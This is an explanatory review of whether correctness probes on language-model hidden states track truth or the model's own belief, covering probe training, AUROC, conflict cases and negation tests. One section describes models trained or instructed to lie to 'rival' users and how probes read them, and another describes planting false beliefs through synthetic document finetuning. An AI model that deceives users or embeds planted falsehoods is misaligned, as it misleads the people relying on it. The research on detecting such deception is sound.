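# Do correctness probes read the truth or the model's belief?

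## What is a correctness probe, and what would it mean for it to track belief?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked, usually against an answer key, and then apply it to unmarked answers. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so it would be useful to detect errors without a search engine or a human expert.

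The probe's only input is the model's internals. If a model has learned a falsehood during training, its internals may look much as they do when it has the fact right. A probe with a good score might be tracking either the truth of the answers or what the model believes, since the two coincide on most questions.

### Hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list in turn, using the token's current numbers and those of the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and has about four thousand numbers in a small model. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

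Information flows only from earlier words to later ones. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The earth is round." The hidden state at "The" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, while the one at "round" has received information from every earlier word. If the model computes whether the sentence is true, the end is a sensible place to look for the result.

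### Training the probe

The procedure that Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, followed is typical:

1. Put a set of questions to the model and let it answer freely.
2. Compare each answer with the key and label it 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong).
3. Run the question and answer through the model and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
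5. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression, p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until correct answers tend to get high values of p and wrong answers low ones. For example, if a hidden state had only two entries, h = (2, −1), and the trained classifier had w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, then w·h + b would be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p would be about 0.73.

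*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler method. It averages the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, averages those for questions it got wrong, and uses the difference between the two averages as w. As few as 160 training questions were enough for a robust probe. The hidden states come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so the probe can predict whether the model will succeed but cannot score one answer above another.

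### Scoring the probe

The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if a probe scores two correct answers 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

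The AUROC also depends on which pairs we count. Suppose the answers scored 0.9 and 0.2 respond to one question and those scored 0.4 and 0.6 respond to another. The probe scores the correct answer higher on the first question and the wrong answer higher on the second, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5, although the pooled AUROC is still 0.75.

By this measure, the choice of token matters a good deal. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with trivia questions from TriviaQA. Probes scored 0.76 at the last token of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response, and 0.85 at the end of the exact answer (for example, the word "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut). The best layer tends to be past the middle of the model. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed reasoning models at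 the boundary between the chain of thought and the final answer, and found a broad plateau in probe performance at about 60–65% of the depth.

### What people want it for

Someone with a working probe could withhold doubtful answers or attach an honest confidence estimate to each. The most demanding use is selection, which means sampling several answers to the same question and returning the one the probe scores highest. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. On 39 test questions where the four sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, the probe picked a right answer 34 times, against 23 expected from a random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length, was right 35 times, so a good score may prove less than it seems to.

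Choosing among several answers to the same question requires ranking them, and the reasoning-model probes did this poorly. On Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, Xi and colleagues measured a within-question AUROC of 0.650. On every dataset, the within-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the AUROC pooled across questions. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer, and far worse than a perfect selector. Xi and colleagues concluded that their probe mainly detects which questions the model knows, and used it to estimate confidence instead.

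### The signals it competes with

A probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through a text interface do not normally provide. So to be worth using, it has to improve on the signals that come with the output.

The measure that takes the least compute is token probability. The model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and one can take the average or the minimum over the answer. But these probabilities reflect more than the facts. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) note in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are.

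One can also ask the model directly whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). This separated right answers from wrong ones, and worked better in larger models and when the model first saw several of its other attempts, though models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were. A cruder variant is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. Xi and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-14B names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and states a confidence of 85. The probe scored the same wrong answer at 0.665, which is lower but still too high to be much of a warning.

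The last signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Since a model can phrase one answer in many ways, it helps to compare answers by meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the usual method, semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, and computes how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. Entropy is low when one group dominates, which is meant to indicate a reliable answer.

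All of this, together with the question and the answer text, is output-side information. A probe can score well on its own and still add nothing to a detector that already uses that information.

### Early history

The first truth probes mostly classified ready-made statements, using models that are now obsolete. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what models know, as distinct from what they say, without using truth labels. Their method wrote out each yes–no question twice, once with each answer, and looked for a direction in the hidden states that gave the two versions confident probabilities adding up to one. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own adjusted outputs. Azaria and Mitchell instead trained a classifier on sentences labeled true or false about five topics and tested it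 on a sixth, reaching average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. They described it as detecting what the model "believes", although they had trained it on the truth, so the ambiguity between truth and belief was already present in this early work. Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt the classifier on another model and found that, without negated sentences in its training data, it did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of that criticism with cleaner data that included negations. In larger models they found a linear "truth direction", and by altering hidden states they could make a model treat false statements as true.

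### True, endorsed, probable, frequent

An answer can have four properties that are easy to confuse because they usually occur together: it is true, the model endorses it when asked, the model gives it a high probability, and the model produces it often.

Truth and probability differ most clearly in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. In Marks and Tegmark's data, the correlation between truth and the model's log probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. A probe that measured only how probable a text is would tend to score the false statements above the true ones.

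An answer can appear in nearly every sample even though no single phrasing of it is very probable, because it can be worded in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question, and the model has to divide its probability between them. Azaria and Mitchell describe a case where the truth has many phrasings and the error has few, so one wrong sentence is more probable than any single correct one.

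The answers a model endorses can also differ from the ones it gives often, since random sampling sometimes produces an answer that the model rejects when asked about it afterwards. Some errors are probable, frequent and endorsed, which makes them the hardest test for a probe. The standard collection is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest models originally did worst on it because they had learned human errors from human text, but by the time of its update, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the most capable models were often the best. The update also added a version with one true and one false option per question.

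### "Belief" as a working term

Unless another sense is specified, a model believes its answer if it endorses that answer when asked. This is called self-judgement, and Lu (2026) measures it in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* with a separate prompt after the model has answered: "Do you believe the answer above is correct? Answer only with Yes or No." The probabilities of the two words give a score, and Lu's main analyses keep only clear verdicts, with scores of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The probe's input is the hidden state at the final token of the answer, before this question appears, so the probe cannot simply pick up the "Yes".

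Asking a model what it believes is a convenient measure of belief, but a disputable one. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model inspects anything internal when asked about its beliefs, since it only needs to produce a reply that fits its training. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a belief as firmly held only when the model's answers stay consistent across related questions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently framed requests about the same uncertain event, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and tested whether one hidden number, read as a degree of belief, could predict the responses. For the most capable models, it ranked held-out responses correctly roughly 80–95% of the time, and the probabilities these models stated were good measures of the number. Weaker models were much less coherent.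 These results are mildly reassuring about asking strong models, but they may not extend to Lu's models, which have at most 14 billion parameters, and they concern events such as a patient's illness rather than the correctness of the model's own answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss the sceptics Emily Bender and Murray Shanahan, who argue that a system that only predicts the next word has no notion of truth and so cannot have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. Interpretationists require less for belief. They hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism*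 (2025) defends attributing beliefs to language models in a modest sense, much as we might say that an animal has beliefs without supposing that they are just like ours.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, logically coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the representation it reads. In their earlier paper, they imagine someone who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle says, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's opinions. Similarly, a probe could extract a more accurate verdict from a model than the one the model acts on.

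A probe's score need not be a degree of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, observe that a score of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot classify the statement. We can instead check how the probe ranks answers when the answer key and the model's self-judgement disagree. A probe that tracks belief should rank wrong answers the model endorses above right answers it rejects, and a probe that tracks truth should do the reverse.

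## Why would a probe trained on true labels learn belief instead?

Labels of objective correctness determine which answers a probe should separate, but not which feature of the hidden states it uses to separate them. If belief does the job almost as well as truth, the probe may end up reading belief. The argument has three steps:

1. Truth and belief agree on most training examples, so a classifier that reads belief fits the labels nearly as well as one that reads truth.
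2. A hidden state depends only on the input text and the model's weights, so facts about the world can reach the probe only through what the model learned.
3. When several features predict the labels, a simple probe leans on the strongest one, and that may be belief.

### A belief readout with a good score

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and then judges each of them, with these results:

| | Endorsed | Rejected | Total |
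|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 560 | 40 | 600 |
| Wrong | 100 | 300 | 400 |

A probe that reads only the model's belief would output 1 for every answer the model endorses and 0 for every answer the model rejects. It would classify 560 + 300 = 860 answers correctly, or 86%.

Its AUROC is also good. Pairing each of the 600 correct answers with each of the 400 wrong ones gives 240,000 pairs. The probe ranks 560 × 300 = 168,000 of these correctly and ties on 68,000, which count half, so the AUROC is 202,000/240,000 = 0.84. In the remaining 40 × 100 = 4,000 pairs, the model rejects the correct answer and endorses the wrong one. The probe ranks all of these backwards, but they are less than 2% of all pairs, so they barely affect the score.

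A noisy truth probe that correctly classifies 84% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones also has an AUROC of 0.84, so we can't distinguish it from the belief probe by overall AUROC. If its mistakes are unrelated to what the model endorses, it still scores 0.84 on the conflict cases, where the belief probe scores 0.

A probe's score is more informative when truth and belief often differ. Lu built such a sample by keeping only questions to which a model had given both a right and a wrong answer and had confidently judged both. The model's judgement matched the answer's actual correctness in only 55% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and subject. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, judged 1,719 of its 2,307 wrong answers to maths problems to be correct. A yes-or-no readout of belief would have an AUROC of just 0.59 on that sample, so a probe that scored 0.8 there would have to use more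 than the model's verdict. Ordinary test sets contain far fewer disagreements, so they don't allow this check.

### What a hidden state can contain

If a country moves its capital the day after a model finishes training, a sentence that correctly named the capital becomes false. But the text and the weights haven't changed, so the hidden states are identical and any probe gives the sentence the same score as before.

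The point also applies to facts that never change. If the training text contained nothing relevant to a question, or consistently supported the wrong answer, the model has no other way to learn the right one. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals, using Llama-3.1-8B. All four had a perfect AUROC. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers and trained the probes again, the AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. This supports the claim that a probe depends on what the model learned. It also suggests that the probes weren't learning facts about animals from the labels alone, a danger that Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to address in 2019.

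A model learns more than it believes, though. It may have picked up evidence against an answer it still endorses. So although a probe is limited by what the model has learned, it may still find more than the model's beliefs.

### Why the strongest feature tends to win

If the hidden states carry both a truth feature and a belief feature, one might expect training on true labels to pick out truth. Lu gives a simple model in which it doesn't. Correctness moves the hidden state by +a or −a along one direction, and self-judgement moves it by +b or −b along another. The probe's direction is the average hidden state of answers that are correct and endorsed, minus the average for answers that are wrong and rejected. On average, wrong answers that the model endorses then outscore correct answers that it rejects by

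4b² − 4a².

If belief moves the hidden state further than correctness does, this is positive and the conflict cases come out backwards.

Lu's formula leaves the conflict cases out of training, but including them may not help. Suppose a = 1, b = 2, the two directions are at right angles, and the difference-of-averages probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues is trained on all 1,000 answers above. Correct answers average 1 on the truth feature and, since the model endorses 560 of the 600, 1.73 on the belief feature. Wrong answers average −1 on both. The probe's weights are the differences between these averages, 2 for truth and 2.73 for belief. A wrong answer that the model endorses scores 2 × (−1) + 2.73 × 2 = 3.47, and a correct answer that it rejects scores −3.47. The probe scores the wrong answer higher even though the labels are perfect and the hidden state contains a perfect truth signal.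 With these counts, that happens whenever b is more than about 1.2 times a.

Logistic regression can do better, because it adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In this noiseless example it could put all its weight on truth and make no mistakes. But researchers usually train it with regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights that makes the probe less likely to memorise noise. If truth moves the hidden state only a tenth as far as belief does, the weight on truth must be ten times as large to have the same effect, which makes the penalty a hundred times as large. When a strong belief feature already gets 86% of answers right, using a faint truth feature may not reduce the errors enough to offset that penalty.

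Other machine learning research suggests that this problem is common. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that even a linear classifier, trained with the loss that logistic regression uses, can depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the labels perfectly. Its training loss still fell to nearly zero on the examples where the shortcut fails, so the loss would not have revealed the problem. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the labels from how easily a model can extract it, and finds that models rely on some easily extracted features more than their predictive value justifies. This bias was weaker in linear models than in nonlinear ones, so linear probes may be less prone to it. Both papers study perception tasks such as image classification, so they don't show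 how strongly a language model represents truth and belief.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument shows that a probe could read belief and still score well, but it doesn't prove that any actual probe does. There are at least two ways for a probe to be more accurate than the model's beliefs.

True labels give the probe information from outside the model. Suppose 90 of the 100 wrong answers that the model endorses are about film casts, and the hidden state reveals the topic. The probe can learn to give lower scores to endorsed answers about films, much like Levinstein and Herrmann's forecaster who bets against his uncle. It would then be more accurate than the model's own judgement. But it would have learned that the model is often wrong about films, rather than learning about films themselves. It would therefore give lower scores to correct answers about films too, and would stop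 helping if the model's errors in new data were mostly on other topics.

The other is that the hidden states may contain evidence that the model didn't use in its answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models for which this was true. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it named "Bob". In the addition task, the Bob version accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same. As they note, the labels fit either one equally well.

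On Bob prompts, probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that has learned Bob's errors and a probe trained and tested on truthful answers. It recovered 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead.

This is good evidence that ambiguous labels don't always lead to the worse reading. But the result depends on how the models came to be wrong. Each had learned to give the right answers in Alice's name, so it contained knowledge that a probe could find. A model that is wrong because it learned a falsehood may not contain that knowledge.

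### Other features that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties besides belief that a probe could learn instead of truth and still do well on the usual datasets. The probe might track whether a statement is true and contains no negation, or whether it is true and easy to check online. It might also track whether textbooks assert the statement, whether most Westerners believe it, or whether it is socially acceptable to assert.

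They argue that larger datasets of the same kind won't remove the problem. To train a probe we need statements whose truth we know, and those tend to be uncontroversial, easily checked and widely believed, but we want to use the probe on statements whose truth we don't know. Mistakes in the labels make things worse. One dataset labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but doubtful. A probe that reads common belief would match that label better than a probe that reads truth.

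The failure of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on negated statements shows that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. In LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model from Meta, probes trained only on affirmative sentences had an accuracy of 81% to 83% on scientific facts and 37% to 41% on their negations, depending on the layer. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from between 72% and 77% to between 43% and 56%. Guessing would give about 50%. Scores well below that suggest that the probe often responded to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" much as it would to "The earth orbits the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative version of every test sentence to the training data, along with negated sentences on the other topic. Accuracy on the negations rose only to between 53% and 63%.

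Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, find two directions in the hidden states. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but the separation reverses when the statement is negated. The two directions agree on affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those learns a mixture of both. Training on affirmative and negated sentences together separates the directions, and the resulting probe classified 94% of simple statements correctly. The same ambiguity arises when truth and belief agree on the training data, but resolving it takes more than adding "not" to some sentences.

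The severity of the problem depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences. The probes handled both kinds only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, compared with about 10% for the general direction. Their shares were equal at layer 12, and after that the general direction's share was larger.

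Whether probes pass the negation test also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues repeated the test on six topics with models of increasing ability. Probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a weakness in the model rather than in probing. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as success. They also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so some of the failures in that model may reflect the choice of layer.

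So the negation problem looks fixable, at least for simple facts. But a probe that handles negation could still be reading belief rather than truth. A model that believes coughing can stop a heart attack should also reject the statement that coughing cannot stop one. A probe that read the model's beliefs would give consistent but wrong answers for both statements, and it would pass a negation test on any facts the model has right.

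### When two labels are identical

In the examples so far, truth and its stand-in disagree on at least a few answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies what happens when they never disagree in training. It uses a game in which a model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals. The prompt gives the value of a secret bit, such as an access flag equal to 1, and a code for reporting it, such as K for 1 and L for 0. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. In this example, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival. The code changes on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter. Some models learned the game through rewards for truthful answers to allies and false ones to rivals. Others were just instructed to deceive rivals.

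The probe predicts the secret bit from the hidden state just before the model answers. If it trains only on conversations with allies, the true bit equals the prescribed answer in every training example, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". Training the probe to predict the truth then produces the same weights as training it to predict the prescribed answer.

With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Reversing the labels reverses which member of each pair ought to score higher, so a probe that ranks 30% of pairs correctly by one label ranks 70% correctly by the other. For a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals, it follows that

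AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

This holds for every model and layer, because it follows from the labels alone.

Such a probe can score near zero on the truth even when the truth is recoverable from the model's hidden states, so a low score doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth or stopped representing it. After reward training, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, lied to rivals on every trial tested. At its last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, averaged over three training runs. The same probe scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on ally and rival conversations together, with the true bit as the label, it scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The new probe also had about twice as many training examples, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from separating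 the two labels.

The identity doesn't determine which label a probe will follow. In several of the models that lied, the probe trained on allies tracked the truth perfectly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, which resembles the pattern Mallen and colleagues found. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same value, whatever the secret bit was. Their probes still tracked the truth at the last layer, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

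The most direct evidence for the ambiguity comes from two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which had received only instructions. Jayabahu trained one on the prompt under test and the other on a prompt with different wording. Under the test prompt, both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies. When rivals replaced allies in the same conversations, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other had 0.986. A researcher who tested them only on allies would have had no reason to prefer either.

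The game's false answers are lies rather than honest mistakes. When a model is honestly mistaken, the right answer may not be in the prompt or the weights. In the game, the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe could succeed by reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it probably wasn't copying a word from the prompt. But no model tested on this version deceived rivals reliably.

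Separating two labels requires examples on which they disagree, and these can be scarce. Jayabahu estimates that finding 25 disagreements takes about 500 examples if the labels agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. If they always agree, no number of examples is enough. The labels disagree on 140 of the 1,000 answers in the table above, but only 40 of those are correct answers that the model rejects.

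## When truth and belief come apart, which does the probe follow?

Researchers can test which one a probe follows by collecting answers on which the model's own judgment already differs from the answer key, or by changing what the model believes while the truth stays the same and checking whether the probe's scores change. On natural disagreements, simple linear probes have mostly matched the model's judgment. They also classify as true many falsehoods that researchers have trained into a model, but the results for role-play and long conversations are mixed.

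### Natural conflict cases

Lu ran the most direct test, using four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) and two sets of questions. Math has 5,549 problems with numerical answers, and Movies has 17,856 questions asking who played a given character in a given film. Math requires several steps of reasoning while Movies requires recalling a name, so a probe that works on both probably isn't relying on something peculiar to either.

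Conflict cases are rare in ordinary samples, so Lu selected for them as described above. Each model answered every question eight times. When a question had both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and kept the pair only if the model gave a clear verdict on both (at least 0.7 or at most 0.3).

Every remaining question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so knowing which questions are easy doesn't help to predict which answers are right. The answers fall into four cells:

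| Cell | Answer | Model's verdict | Qwen2.5-7B, Math | Llama-3.1-8B, Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Endorsed | 2,139 | 927 |
| B | Right | Rejected | 168 | 1,853 |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | 1,719 | 293 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | 588 | 2,487 |

The two models misjudge their own answers in opposite ways. Qwen2.5-7B tended to endorse its wrong maths answers, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of its right answers about films. For both models, a truth probe should score B above C, and a belief probe should score C above B.

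Lu first built difference-of-averages probes from correctness labels alone. He built each probe on one set of questions, tested it on the conflict cases from the other set, and averaged the AUROCs over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. In all eight transfers (four models, two directions), the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs for this backwards ordering ranging from 0.567 to 0.874.

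Since such a probe can mix truth with belief, Lu also used the cell averages to define three directions:

- The mixed direction, the one in Lu's formula above, is A − D.
- The self-judgement direction is S = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]. It compares endorsed with rejected answers, separately among right and wrong ones, and averages the two differences.
- The correctness direction is T = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]. It compares right with wrong answers, separately among endorsed and rejected ones, and averages the two differences.

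The mixed direction is the sum of the other two. T gives each cell equal weight, so the number of right answers the model endorsed doesn't affect it. If the hidden states had a separate, general truth feature, T should have the best chance of finding it.

The table below shows the results for conflict cases in the other set of questions. A score above 0.5 means the ranking follows the model's verdict in the first two score columns, but would mean it follows the truth in the last.

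| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels only | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → Movies | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies → Math | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → Movies | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Movies → Math | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → Movies | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
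| Qwen2.5-14B | Movies → Math | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → Movies | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Movies → Math | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction worked in every transfer, while the correctness direction worked in none. The pattern held when Lu tested the same directions on two sets of questions not used to fit them: 400 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 790 two-option questions from TruthfulQA. Lu inserted each option as though the model had chosen it and asked for a verdict. On the resulting conflict cases, the self-judgement direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823, and the correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487.

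The correctness direction mostly did no better on new questions from the set it came from. It scored between 0.219 and 0.483 in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject, although two of those scores, both from Qwen2.5-7B, were too close to 0.5 to tell which side they fell on. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Math, where the correctness direction scored 0.693 and the self-judgement direction 0.652. So at least one model's hidden states contained some evidence about its maths answers that contradicted its verdicts. But the same direction scored 0.222 on films, so it wasn't a general signal of truth.

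### Why the correctness direction comes out backwards

If the correctness direction had carried no information about the conflict cases, it would have scored about 0.5. A score of 0.167 means that it carries a good deal of information, but in reverse. The definitions show what this requires. For any four cell averages,

B − C = T − S.

Now suppose we score answers along T. The average score of the right but rejected answers, minus that of the wrong but endorsed ones, is

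T·(B − C) = T·T − T·S.

If the two directions were at right angles, T·S would be zero and the right answers would score higher. They score lower, so T·S must be larger than T·T, which means that S is longer than T and points partly the same way. The noiseless example above is too simple for these models because it put truth and belief at right angles, where T would have recovered the truth perfectly.

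The algebra is exact only for average scores on the answers that define the directions. AUROC compares individual answers, but a large reversal in AUROC usually reflects a reversal in the averages. A similar condition applies to a direction from another set of questions. The correctness direction from Math gives reversed scores on Movies if it aligns better with the Movies self-judgement direction than with the Movies correctness direction.

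One possible reason for the overlap, which Lu doesn't test, is that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out how confident the model was. Suppose the hidden states contain only a graded confidence, which averages 0.95 for right answers the model endorsed (cell A), 0.25 for right answers it rejected (B), 0.85 for wrong answers it endorsed (C) and 0.10 for wrong answers it rejected (D). Confidence is then slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, among both endorsed and rejected answers. Averaging those two gaps gives a correctness direction of ½(0.10 + 0.15) = 0.125. Averaging the gaps between endorsed and rejected answers gives a self-judgement direction of ½(0.70 + 0.75) = 0.725. Both directions point towards higher confidence, so when the model's verdict is mistaken, the correctness direction typically ranks the wrong answers it endorsed (0.85) above the right answers it rejected (0.25).

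Lu's regression on answers from all four cells fits this explanation. It estimated how much a transferred score depends on correctness and on the verdict, each with the other held fixed. Scores along the correctness direction depended much more on the verdict (coefficients of 0.347 to 0.685) than on correctness (0.098 to 0.226). Scores along the self-judgement direction also rose with correctness, and in six of the eight transfers its correctness coefficient was larger than that of the correctness direction. We would expect something like this if both directions were noisy measures of the same graded confidence. Comparing right and wrong answers that had the same probability of "Yes" would be a better test.

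### Other explanations and limits

To check whether token probability or length explained the result, Lu removed the part of each score that those two could predict. The self-judgement direction's AUROC exceeded the correctness direction's by 0.138 to 0.761 before this adjustment and by 0.180 to 0.751 after it. Lu also matched the conflict cases on length, and a gap of at least 0.198 remained in every transfer. On the film questions, average token probability, a much simpler signal, did better than the probes. In all four models, it favoured correct answers that the model had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.546 to 0.692.

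Errors in the answer key could also produce false conflicts. Suppose two actors played the same character in different versions of a film, but the key lists only one. A model may correctly name the other and endorse that answer, which the key would mark wrong. Lu found 159 film questions with more than one listed actor, and removing them changed no gap by more than 0.03.

A more serious doubt is that the wording of the question may merely prompt some models to say no, since they rejected most of their right answers. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, Lu asked again with the letters X and Y in place of Yes and No, and swapped their meanings to cancel any preference for one letter. The gap remained positive in all 16 comparisons, although in four it could have been due to chance. With the new letters, two models rejected only 4 and 13 of their right answers on MMLU. The hidden states also come from before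 the question appears, so they would have been little help in predicting a verdict that the question alone produced. Still, they may reflect familiarity or a commitment to the answer rather than a judgement of whether it is correct.

The study's main limitation is its selective sample. Of the 17,856 film questions, only 912, or about 5%, yielded a usable pair of answers for Qwen2.5-7B. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often conflicts occur in normal use, and its AUROCs don't measure how well a probe would do there. It also tests no model above 14 billion parameters. The only probes it tests are directions built from averages, which can miss a truth signal that a logistic regression or a nonlinear classifier would find.

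### Planted false facts

Changing a model's belief about a claim allows a cleaner comparison, because the claim's wording and truth stay fixed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document finetuning, further training on invented documents written as if a falsehood were true. They mixed 40,000 such documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on one falsehood at a time.

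The resulting models behaved as if they believed many of the claims. One model, trained to think that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, also used the higher temperature in related tasks. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their latest training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the planted claims for four turns. Most of the beliefs survived, except those that plainly contradicted basic knowledge.

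To test whether a probe could detect the falsehoods, they trained logistic regressions on hidden states from layer 35 of each altered model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then tested the probes on pairs of statements, one stating the planted claim and the other the real fact. They counted the planted belief as present only if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. This happened at a high rate for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most blatant ones.

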